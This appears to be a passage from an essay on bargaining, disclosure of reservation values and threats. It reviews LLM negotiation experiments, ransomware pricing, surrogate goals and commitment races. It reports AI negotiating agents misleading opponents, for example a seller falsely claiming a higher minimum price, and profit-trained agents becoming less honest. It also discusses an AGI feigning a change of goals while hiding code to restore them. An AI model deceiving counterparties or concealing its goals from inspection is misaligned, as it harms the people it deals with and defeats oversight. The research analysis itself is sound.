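Competition also changes what B should disclose. Ali and colleagues consider two sellers at opposite ends of a line. On a street two kilometres long, with travel costing 10 per kilometre and buyers spread evenly along it, each shop charges 20 if neither knows where the buyer lives. A buyer who lives 200 metres from the right-hand shop then pays 22, including travel. If she instead proves her address to the far shop and conceals it from the near one, the far shop cuts its price to 0 to offset her longer journey. The near shop can infer only that she lives nearby, and charges 10, so she pays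 12. Buyers near the middle do best to prove their address to both shops. Across all buyers, the average cost falls by half, even though each buyer can prove only her exact address or nothing to each shop.

This works because the buyer can tell one shop her address without telling the other. If a data broker sold her address to both, the near shop could raise its price to 16, the highest price at which she would stay.

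### If A insists on full openness

All of this assumes that A responds to whatever B proves with the best offer available. Suppose instead that A can commit in advance to fight any B that does not prove r exactly. B then gets a fight worth r if it proves only a range, and an offer of r if it proves r exactly. Every type of B gets only its reservation value, and A can average 70 instead of 60.2.

Ali and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the seller cannot commit to prices before seeing the evidence. They cite Sher and Vohra (2015), who study a seller who can. The assumption matters because A would regret carrying out its threat. If B proves only that r is between 10 and 35, A gets 40 by fighting but would get 65 by offering 35. B can therefore ignore the threat unless A is bound to carry it out.

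Even if A can bind itself, the threat as stated is weak, because B gets r whether it complies or not. A has to make compliance worthwhile, and if it promises r + 1 for full proof, every type prefers to comply, while A still averages 69 and B 31. Under the strict rule, A must also fight every B that has no evidence to give, which leaves A worse off in those cases than the three-range arrangement would. With these figures, even without the extra 1, the strict rule is better for A only if fewer than about 39% of Bs lack evidence. That is a wide margin, so the objection seems sound wherever A can bind itself.

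A may not need to bind itself. It can get the same result by treating anything short of full proof as a sign that r is 10. This is the third outcome described earlier for all-or-nothing proof, and it remains possible when B can prove ranges. B's owner can counter it by publicly committing, before learning how much a fight would cost, to prove the range and nothing more. B's refusal to go further then gives A no reason to think that B is weak. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Glode, Opp and Zhang in which a buyer commits to a disclosure plan in this way, and all the worthwhile trades take place.

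Such a policy doesn't defeat a binding threat. If A is bound to fight anyone who holds back and B is bound to hold back, they always fight. A then gets 40, B averages 30, and the remaining 30 is wasted. So it matters who binds itself first and makes sure the other side knows. If B does, A's best reply is to make the three offers and take 60.2 instead of 40. If A does, B's best reply is to prove everything for the extra 1.

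## What happens when people and AI agents know the other side's limit

In theory, a side that knows the other's limit and can make a final offer leaves the other side nothing beyond that limit. Most AI agents in experiments haven't behaved this way. Many did worse when they knew the other side's limit, although training for profit changed that. Some models divide the gains very unevenly when both limits are known.

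### When limits stay hidden

People often reach agreement even when one of them has private information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reviews laboratory experiments on this. Davis and Hyndman (2021) found high agreement rates and little delay, which they attributed to experience, customary practice and the chance to communicate. Camerer and colleagues (2019) found that the text of free-form messages helped predict the outcome, so people may unintentionally reveal something about their position. A 1989 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton suggests that this does them little harm if their walk-away point is weak and neither side can make a final offer.

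Liang and Xu then ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents built on nine large language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a seller makes goods for 30 each and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

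In the core runs, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus. These results don't show that secrecy is harmless in a dispute like the one between A and B. An agent whose refusal ends the talks gets nothing, so it has a strong reason to settle, whereas B gets r by refusing.

Secrecy slowed the agents down. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational agents would have taken 1.25. Each prompt stated how much each side would lose per round of delay, and at those rates the agents kept only 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% for rational agents. Liang and Xu treat the 66.2% figure as a stress test, because AI agents can exchange offers in seconds.

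Buyers with low demand have a reason to reveal this, since it justifies a smaller payment, and buyers with high demand have a reason to imitate them. On average, agents playing low-demand buyers signalled their true position in about 65% of their turns, and those playing high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in about 14%. But the imitation was rarest when buyers were impatient, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

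The agents also divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the buyer's predicted share was about 13%, but the AI buyers got 40%. When the buyer was the patient one, the predicted share was 91% and the actual share was 71%. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was about 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The patience figures in the prompts had a much larger effect than the model's capability, so results from one fixed prompt may not hold under another.

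The theory so far assumes that B never accepts less than r, but the weakest models often accepted deals worse than walking away. In 19.2% of their negotiations, at least one side agreed to a contract on which it should have expected a loss, even though the prompts told the agents to refuse such contracts. The rate was 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the strongest. Most of these mistakes came from buyers who promised to pay more than they could expect to earn from resale. An agent that makes such mistakes can end up below its reservation value even if nobody else knows that value.

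### When only one side knows

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested what happens when one AI agent knows the other's limit. Two agents bargained over a cheap everyday item, such as a kilogram of rice or a loaf of bread. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

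The seller's limit always came from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half. For rice, the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00. Every possible pair could therefore have agreed on $2.10. The agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of cases under every condition, but this design made it unlikely that secrecy would prevent one.

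Five models each played 320 bargains, 80 in each of four information conditions. The table shows the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's. Zero means an even split, and a negative number means the buyer got more.

| Model | Both know the other's limit | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.05 |
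| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

When both limits were known, the split was close to even. When only one side knew, that side got less than half with every model and in both roles. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller who knew the buyer's limit got 29% of the surplus and the buyer got 70%. If the seller's limit was $1.50 and the buyer's $2.70, the price would be about $1.85. In theory, an informed seller who could make a final offer would charge $2.70.

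The comparison with the last column is more directly relevant to disclosure. When the seller learns the buyer's limit, the buyer's share is 15 to 18 percentage points higher than when both limits are hidden, depending on the model. When the buyer learns the seller's limit, the seller's share is 5 to 21 points higher. In all ten comparisons, the side whose limit became known did better.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain this by anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later ones towards it. The uninformed side opens with an ambitious price, and the informed side gives ground towards it. The informed side opens less ambitiously, possibly because it has no reason to make an offer it knows the other side can't accept. In the rice example, a seller who knows that the buyer's limit is $2.70 has no reason to ask for more, but a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit may well bid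 $1.20, which is below that limit. The midpoint of these two prices, $1.95, already favours the buyer.

The informed agents tried to mislead their opponents. A separate AI model rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading without an outright lie. Misleading opponents didn't win them a better price on average, although it could work in a single bargain. In one case where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose true minimum for a loaf was $1.32 claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price.

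These bargains differ from the dispute between A and B in two ways that may matter. First, both sides named prices at the same time, so neither could make a final offer. As we saw earlier, A needs the power to make a final offer, as well as knowledge of B's limit, to push B down to r. This difference could explain why the informed side failed to take everything, but not why it got less than half. Second, the prompts gave the uninformed side a range for the informed side's limit but didn't mention that the informed side knew the uninformed side's limit. An agent that had knowingly disclosed its limit might open less boldly.

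### Knowing without profiting

The informed agents might have failed to take in what they were told. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, checked this by reading the reasoning that agents wrote before each offer. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. This is different from knowing its walk-away point, but it should be just as useful to a good negotiator, who could concede what the other side values most and ask for something in return.

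The agents understood the information. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers correctly identified which terms mattered most to the seller, and in which direction, more than 70% of the time. But when only the seller was informed, its payoff fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal. With only 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's loss might be due to chance, but there is no sign that it gained. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%.

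Sellers mostly used what they knew to give buyers what they wanted. When a seller gave way on the buyer's preferred model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of what it was when the buyer gave way. The first price either side named predicted the final price much better than the importance each side placed on price, which fits the anchoring explanation. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down, before every offer, what they would concede and what they would ask for in exchange. This didn't bring the deals closer to the best available, and among informed agents the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

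An older experiment, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), suggests the opposite. Copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took turns making offers, with the seller going first. When both knew each other's limits and the prompts described them as busy and keen to close quickly, the seller got about 78% of the surplus. When only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the seller's share fell to about half, as the theory would predict.

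It is unclear why the two experiments disagree. The order of offers probably isn't the reason, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried alternating offers in preliminary runs and got similar results. The instructions may matter more. Deng and colleagues told their agents to be strategic and aggressive, whereas the rice buyer in the later experiment was a budget-conscious shopper who would pay a little extra for convenience. Deng and colleagues also call their results a proof of concept, since they used only one model and expected the outcomes to change as models improved.

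### Training for profit

If untrained agents are bad at using what they know, training might help. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. The score was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained buyers that knew the seller's limit against an untrained seller, and sellers that knew the buyer's limit against an untrained buyer. They then tested the trained agents in all four information conditions.

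The table shows how much one of the two training methods changed the average price, as a fraction of the surplus. A change of −0.45 means 45% of the surplus moved from the seller to the buyer.

| Who knows the other's limit | Trained buyer, untrained seller | Trained seller, untrained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.31 | +0.37 |
| Only the buyer | −0.45 | +0.33 |
| Only the seller | −0.19 | +0.35 |
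| Neither | −0.21 | +0.48 |

Trained buyers gained most when they knew the seller's limit, so they seem to have learned to use it. Part of the difference may be that the price had further to fall, if untrained sellers did well when only the buyer knew the other side's limit, as they did with the larger models. Trained sellers gained about as much, or more, when they did not know the buyer's limit. They seem to have learned to demand high prices in general, and hiding the buyer's limit from them would not have protected the buyer.

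The second training method produced an even more extreme seller. Its average price was 102.5% of the way from its own limit to the buyer's, so on average, buyers paid more than the item was worth to them. The buyer's average payoff dropped from 63% of the surplus to a loss of 3%. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose by about 28 percentage points, so the seller's average payoff rose by only 18% of the surplus. The theory doesn't allow for such prices, because a buyer that respected its own limit would have refused them.

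Training also made the agents less honest. On the scale from 0 to 4, the buyer's honesty fell by about 0.35 and the seller's by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the method. The training score counted only profit, so it didn't reward deception directly. When one model learned to play both roles against itself, the result favoured the seller, and the agents lost some of the available surplus because they closed fewer deals. In one of these bargains, a bag of salt worth at most $6.17 to the buyer sold for $6.50 after the agents exchanged friendly messages about finding a fair price.

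The experiment used a single small model, trained with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and its untrained opponents were equally weak. A stronger buyer might have refused to pay above its limit, but a stronger seller might also learn to take more without losing so many deals.

### When both limits are disclosed

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, some newer than any in the experiments above. Each model again played against copies of itself. In their bargaining game, a buyer and a seller exchange up to six messages, and the last message can only accept or reject an offer. The agents know either exactly what the item is worth to each side or only whether there is a price worthwhile to both.

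The side that opens also makes the last offer, in the fifth message. In theory, this side should keep almost the whole surplus when both limits are known and there is no penalty for waiting. Erdogan and colleagues score each result as four times the product of the buyer's and seller's shares. An even split scores 1, and a failed negotiation or a completely one-sided deal scores 0.

When the models knew both limits exactly, Grok 4.7's average score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's from 0.77 to 0.57. A deal that gives one side 96% of the surplus scores about 0.15. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, and Claude Opus 5.5 divided the surplus evenly. Models can therefore respond to the same disclosure in opposite ways, so an agent deciding whether to reveal its limit needs to know which kind of opponent it faces.

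Full disclosure did the most damage in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. The buyers and sellers each submitted one price simultaneously, and a pair traded if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Claude Opus 5.5 agents captured 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew just the ranking of buyers and sellers, but only 64.1% with full information. Grok 4.7 agents' share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%.

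The agents demanded better prices once they knew the others' limits, and profitable trades failed. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If the seller asks for 75 because the buyer can pay it, and the buyer bids 45 because the seller can accept it, they don't trade. Schelling's hagglers who bargain by letter fail in the same way.

Disclosure can also help agents find better deals. In another game, two agents swapped goods that they valued differently. Claude Sonnet 5 agents captured 72.1% of the possible gains when they knew only which good the other preferred, and 85.6% when they knew its exact values. With GPT-6 Sol, the same change lowered the share from 97.7% to 90.8%, and agents made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but shrank the total. Weaker negotiators seem to benefit because they learn of trades they would have missed. Stronger ones already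 find most of these trades, so the extra detail mainly helps them claim a bigger share.

The sums in all of these experiments are imaginary. Erdogan and colleagues describe one trial with real money, Anthropic's Project Deal of December 2025, in which Claude agents spent a week bargaining for about seventy people and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. That is evidence about the effect of an agent's skill, but not about the effect of knowing the other side's limit.

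### Agents that give their limits away

Even if most agents make poor use of a known limit, an owner may worry about meeting one that uses it well. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured the loss from disclosure in that case. AI agents acted for a person in 1,435 test scenarios, such as seeking a refund, disputing a medical bill or selling a bicycle. The other side followed a fixed script. If the agent stated its limit, the other side offered exactly that amount and refused to improve on it. If the agent revealed a weakness such as a deadline, the other side gave up at most half of the surplus.

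A simple rule-based agent that negotiated carefully got 70% of the best possible gain. When Liu added one sentence to its messages stating its limit, it got nothing above that limit in any agreement. The opponent's script guarantees this result, so the experiment measures how much an agent loses by disclosing its limit to an ideal exploiter, not how likely it is to meet one. Liu describes the script as deliberately harsher than today's AI negotiators.

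The experiment also measured how often AI agents disclose their limits when they shouldn't. Seventeen openly available models told the other side their limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu ran them with their reasoning switched off or set low, so the same models might be more careful if they had room to plan their messages. Still, an owner can't assume that an agent will keep r secret, and a leak brings none of the benefits of disclosing r in exchange for something.

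A limit can hurt its owner even if the agent never mentions it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had buyer agents bargain over real products such as cars and electronics, with budgets at five levels, from 20% below the seller's wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The buyers had instructions to get the lowest possible price and not reveal their budgets. Those with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products than those with small budgets. The seller didn't know the budget, so the difference seems to come from how the buyer behaved when it could afford to give way. Some buyers also spent more than their budget allowed, and some sellers accepted less than the goods had cost them.

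*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes how the size and timing of an agent's concessions, the shape of the path they follow and the point where they level off can each reveal how close the agent is to its limit. If a buyer raises its bid by 10, then by 5, then by 2, the seller may reasonably guess that the limit is not far above the last bid. The analysis covers only passive observers, and an opponent that chose its offers to test the buyer could presumably learn more.

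*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* reports that AI agents concede too much and give in to anchors and pressure when they face rational or hostile opponents in auctions, markets and games about paying for shared goods. Such an opponent may not need to learn an agent's limit if it can keep pressing until the agent stops conceding.

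## Threats fitted to a known weakness

An agent that knows B's walk-away point can push B down only to that point, but a threat can push B lower by making it worse to walk away. The threatener needs to know which harm would hurt B most to choose what to threaten, and how much that harm would hurt to decide what to demand.

### Threats and hard offers

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario, written to test AI agents, in which a dishonest company offers a restaurant owner called David a place in its online directory for a large fee. If David declines, he is no worse off than if the company had never contacted him, so this is only a hard offer. The company then phones to say that it will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant unless he buys the listing. This is a threat, because it leaves David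 worse off whether he pays or refuses.

Once the company threatens David, there is a surplus to bargain over, because a payment spares him the rumours and saves the company the cost of spreading them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise treats the payoffs of extortion as equivalent to those of bargaining over gains from trade. A company that knows how much the rumours would hurt David is therefore in the same position as A when A knows r.

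The line between threats and hard offers is not always clear. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes two players who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. A player who refuses to take less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, and one who asks for $50 seems reasonable. But a barista also withholds a $3.95 latte until the customer pays.

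A threat is harder to make believable than an ordinary offer. If David refuses, spreading the rumours would cost the company money and gain it nothing, so a company that is free to choose would drop the matter. Schelling thought this lack of incentive to follow through set threats apart. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, listed four ways to make a victim believe a threat anyway. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would forfeit by backing down, make the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that Hitler made his threats believable by actually being irrational.

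The victim's belief in the threat also limits how much the threatener can extract. If the harm would cost the victim 80 and the victim thinks there is a 50% chance the threatener will carry it out, the victim will pay at most 40. A threatener who knows the victim's weakness therefore gains little from it if the victim doesn't believe the threat.

### The price of a known weakness

Suppose the threatened harm would cost the victim L, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and inflicting it would cost the threatener 20. The victim knows the threatener has bound itself to punish any refusal, so it pays any demand up to L.

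If the threatener doesn't know L and demands d, a fraction d/100 of victims refuse. The threatener's average payoff is

d(100 − d)/100 − 20d/100 = (80d − d²)/100,

which is greatest when d is 40. At that price 60% of victims pay, which brings in 24 on average, and punishing the other 40% costs 8 on average, so the threatener is left with 16. Victims lose 32 on average, of which 24 is payments and 8 is harm.

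If the threatener knows L, the loss the victim would suffer if the threat were carried out, it demands L and always collects. It collects 50 on average, which is also the victim's average loss. Victims with L below 40 are no worse off than when L was private, because they refused the demand then and suffered L. Victims with L above 40 paid 40 then and now pay L.

Disclosure has the benefit that the threatener no longer has to punish anybody, but disclosure also makes threats more attractive. Suppose a threat costs 20 to prepare, perhaps because the threatener has to break into a computer network. A threatener that doesn't know L would lose 4 on average, so it leaves everyone alone. A threatener that knows L goes ahead whenever L is above 20, and victims lose 48 on average.

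Proving a range instead of an exact figure helps victims only if they would be threatened anyway. Suppose threats cost nothing to prepare and each victim proves whether its L lies between 0 and 10, between 10 and 40, or between 40 and 100. The threatener's best demands are then 0, 10 and 40. Every victim pays, nobody suffers the harm, and the average loss falls from 32 to 27. But if a threat costs 20 to prepare, the same proofs let the threatener identify which victims are worth threatening. It collects 40 from every victim in the top range, so the average loss rises from 0 to 24. Victims who are safe only because threats are unprofitable would do better to disclose nothing.

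### Choosing what to attack

A threatener may also have several possible targets. Suppose the victim has two assets, and losing each would cost it between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely and the two losses independent. The threatener can threaten only one asset, and carrying out the threat still costs it 20.

| What the threatener knows | Its demand | Chance that it has to punish | Its average payoff | Victim's average loss |
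|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40% | 16 | 32 |
| Which asset the victim values more | 51 | 26% | 33 | 47 |
| The exact value of one asset, but not of the other | that value | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| The exact value of both | the higher value | 0 | 67 | 67 |

The third row assumes that the threatener attacks the asset whose value it knows. In the second row, the victim has revealed which of the two assets it cares about more, but no numbers. That still doubles the threatener's average payoff and more than covers a preparation cost of 20. A victim that hides its reservation value but reveals its priorities may therefore still attract a threat.

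### What ransomware gangs look for

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim the key. It largely avoids the problem Ellsberg described, because the attacker does the harm first and can punish a refusal by doing nothing. If the threatener in the example above loses nothing by punishing a refusal, it demands 50 and averages 25 when it doesn't know L, and still averages 50 when it does.

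Early ransomware attackers charged every victim the same price, but many gangs now try to estimate what each victim would pay. According to *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, gangs may look up a company's yearly revenue or use insurance documents found during the attack. Some also sell the decryption key, a promise not to publish stolen files, and a report on how the criminals got in, either separately or in combination.

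Meurs and colleagues analysed 382 attacks that victims had reported to the Dutch police or taken to a firm that handles such incidents. According to the paper's abstract, insured victims who paid a ransom paid 2.8 times as much as uninsured victims who paid, and data theft multiplied the ransom by 5.5. The paper's list of contributions gives these figures as 2.7 and 4.4. Ransoms were 0.12% larger for each 1% increase in the victim's revenue, so gangs seem to have charged large companies more, though far less than in proportion to their size.

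The raw figures differ even more. Insured companies in the Dutch data paid about €708,000 on average and uninsured ones about €133,000, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. This gap is consistent with criminals reading the policy and raising the ransom, but Meurs and colleagues suggested that insured victims may be willing to pay more because somebody else bears the cost. Separating the two explanations would require comparing insured victims whose policies the attackers had found with those whose policies they hadn't.

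Insurance doesn't seem to make ransom payments more common. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, found no evidence that it did in 481 Dutch police and incident-response cases. The 65 professionals interviewed for *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and MacColl, 2023) were divided on the question. The paper's model suggests that insurance's effect depends on how badly the attack disrupts the business and whether the criminals have stolen sensitive data.

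The later paper by Meurs and colleagues also shows how gangs sort their victims. When they expect little money from a victim, they ask for a fixed price, since haggling takes time. They make high opening demands of richer victims and then offer discounts. Victims paid more often after a high demand and a large discount than after a low fixed price, but this doesn't mean that high demands persuade people to pay, since the gangs had picked out the likely payers before naming a price.

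Ransomware does less harm to organisations that can restore their files from backups, and GÉANT's *University of Twente Maps Decision-Making Process for Ransomware Victims* reports that they were about 27 times less likely to pay. Gangs responded by searching for and deleting backups, and by stealing data before encrypting it, because a backup doesn't prevent publication. Help Net Security's *What makes ransomware victims less likely to pay up?* reports that 40% of victims paid when criminals had stolen data and 25% when they had not. GÉANT's summary, however, says that data theft didn't affect how often victims paid, so other differences between the two groups may explain this gap.

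Victims also need to believe that paying will help. In the cases Meurs and colleagues studied, 2.5% of those who paid never received a key, and another 6.7% received one that was late, incomplete or unusable at first. The gangs usually kept their word, which makes it easier to charge the next victim.

Insurers that cover kidnapping have long worried about the same kind of leak, so they commonly require customers to keep the policy secret, and a customer who reveals it may lose the cover. A kidnapper who knows that an insurer will pay has reason to demand more and hold out longer. Secrecy is harder for a company whose insurance policy is stored on a server that criminals have broken into.

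### Refusing to pay

A threatener that is certain the victim will never pay can only lose money by making a threat. The hard part is convincing the threatener. In the example, a victim that refuses every demand but deters nobody loses 50 on average, compared with 32 if it pays whenever the demand is below L. Refusing every demand is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more than 36% of the threats. Against a threatener that knows L and demands all of it, refusing costs the victim nothing extra, because it loses L either way.

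Refusing to pay seems to work better for some victims than for others. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares a single victim facing many would-be extorters to a government that does not negotiate with terrorists. Each refusal deters the other extorters. When one extorter faces many victims, extortion works well and is hard to resist, since a punishment that costs the extorter money today can frighten other victims into paying. Ransomware gangs usually face many victims. By 2025 the UK government had proposed to ban operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms, and criminals may find a legal ban easier to believe than a company's own promise not to pay.

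### Hiding what one values

Hiding one's values is the most obvious defence, but it is hard because an agent has to act on them. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and Miller and colleagues think that observers could do the same with an advanced AI system. The system could sometimes mislead them, but only by acting against its own interests. Only completely random behaviour would reveal nothing, and it would not achieve the system's goals. Secrecy would be even harder for an AI system that operated across great distances, because it would have to store copies of its code in many places.

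Keeping L secret doesn't prevent the harm caused by guessing. In the example, a threatener that doesn't know L sets a price that 40% of victims refuse, then punishes them. Secrecy protects victims best when threats are expensive to prepare.

### Changing one's own goals

An AI system might be able to rewrite its goals so that it would hate giving in to blackmail. Miller and colleagues discuss an AGI, a system with general abilities like a person's, that initially wants only to make paperclips. Normally it has good reason to keep that goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if its goals changed. But if blackmailers can see that it would now rather lose paperclips than give in, they will probably leave it alone, and it may end up with more paperclips than if it had kept its original goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had earlier suggested a taste for revenge as another such change,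 because it can deter attackers who see that the system would retaliate even at a loss to itself.

The change works only if others can observe it. But an AGI that publishes all its goals to prove that it won't pay also reveals what it values. A blackmailer that doubts the refusal, or has already bound itself to punish, then knows exactly what to attack. Miller and colleagues suggest that AGIs could submit their code to a program that reveals their goals and nothing else about them. To defend against threats, it would be safer to use a program that certified only the refusal to pay.

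Others would also have reason to doubt that the AGI had changed its goals, because it would do best by convincing everybody that it had changed while keeping its old ones. Or it might really change but hide a computer virus near its code to restore the old goals later. Miller and colleagues expect that an AGI would spend resources looking for such a virus left by its earlier self, which makes changing its goals less worthwhile.

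The new goal is also hard to write correctly because blackmail is hard to define. An AGI that refused every demand backed by a possible loss might also refuse ordinary trades. Miller and colleagues point out that an AGI would still want to be able to bribe some enemies to become allies.

A special case is the threat of enormous harm with a tiny probability, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Somebody might claim to control the universe and threaten to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the paperclip maker hands over a little money. Even if it puts the chance of this at one in a trillion, the expected loss may exceed the payment. The AGI could ignore very unlikely events that a blackmailer invokes, but it would then need to tell these apart from real dangers that are also unlikely.

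### Surrogate goals

Another proposal is to expect threats and try to redirect them. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, while he was at CLR. Tobias Baumann named the idea surrogate goals in 2017.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, makes herself care just as strongly about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob, who wants her money, can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes a harmless sphere. Baumann tentatively compares Alice's concern about the sphere to the strong reactions some people have when somebody burns a flag.

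Alice should respond to Bob's new threat exactly as she would have responded to the old one. Bob would go back to threatening her life if she were less willing to pay, and she would attract more threats if she were more willing. In the numerical example, a perfect surrogate goal therefore saves the victim only the 8 it lost on average to punishments. The victim still pays 24 on average, and the threatener still earns 16.

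When the threatener knows L, a surrogate goal does not reduce the victim's loss on these numbers. The victim always pays in full and the threatener never has to punish, so the whole loss of 50 is money. Surrogate goals reduce the damage when the two sides misjudge each other, which happens more often when they keep secrets, but they do not remove the exploitation that disclosure makes possible. Baumann acknowledges that Alice may still lose resources to extortion and suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

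Another difficulty is that the threatener may know things about its own costs that the victim doesn't. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this problem quantitatively. For example, suppose the sphere costs the threatener anything from 15 to 25 to make, while the original harm still costs 20. Threateners for whom the sphere costs more than 20 will keep threatening the original goal, and the victim's average loss will be about 28 instead of 24. If the victim treated the sphere as about 8% worse than the original harm, all of them would threaten the sphere instead. The victim would pay more, but its average loss would fall to about 26. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes this as a trade-off between successfully redirecting threats and keeping a strong bargaining position.

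Alice must also convince Bob that she cares about the sphere. People can see her avoid death, but they will probably never see her avoid platinum spheres, because a good surrogate goal doesn't interfere with the rest of her life. She could waste some money on preventing spheres to prove she is serious. Baumann hopes that AI systems could avoid this expense if others can inspect their goals. Surrogate goals may also fail to protect a group. If each member of a family chooses a different one, Bob may prefer to threaten one person's life, because that frightens all of them.

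Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments that tried to give AI agents a surrogate goal. They used 101 scenarios like David's, in which the threatener threatens either ordinary harm or to burn an equal amount of its own money. An agent with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often. Instructing a model to behave this way worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which the model decides whether it faces a threat to burn money, rewrites any such threat as the equivalent ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. They separated the steps partly because a model that knew the threat was harmless might be less willing to give in.

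The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while the further training changed them by about 9 points. With GPT-3.5, though, the procedure often failed because the model refused to rewrite the threat, leaving usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

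The models came from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer ones may behave differently. Some at first tended to refuse every threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to write more detailed instructions before they could test the surrogate goal. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to respond to a harmless threat as if it were real, but it had no active threatener who could choose between the two targets, so it did not test whether a threatener would believe this and change its target.

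## When the other side knows how an agent decides

Surrogate goals protect Alice only if Bob can predict how she will respond to his threats. But being predictable is also risky, even when everyone already knows what an agent values.

Suppose everyone knows that r is 30, and A can make a final offer. As before, A keeps 70 if B accepts anything better than a fight. But if A knows that B turns down anything below 45, A offers 45 and keeps 55. The only difference is B's decision procedure, the rule or program that turns what it observes into choices.

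### Moving first against an agent that always responds

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, and the one who swerves gets −10. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, they crash and each gets −100. With these payoffs, a driver should swerve if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the other will go straight.

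Suppose one driver always chooses the best response to whatever he sees, and the other driver knows it. She throws her steering wheel out of the window in plain view. He swerves, because −10 is better than −100, and she gets 10. She needs to know only that he is watching and will respond. If he isn't looking, she has only lost her own ability to swerve.

An agent can therefore gain by openly declining information. *Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people were about to play one of two games. Each person could find out for free which game it was, and the other player learned whether they had done so before the game began. Participants recognised that declining the information could make the other player more cooperative, and they declined it roughly as the theory of rational play predicts.

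*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that the agents he calls consequentialists have the same weakness as the driver who watches. They choose only by the expected results of their actions and ignore how their options came about. They are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do.

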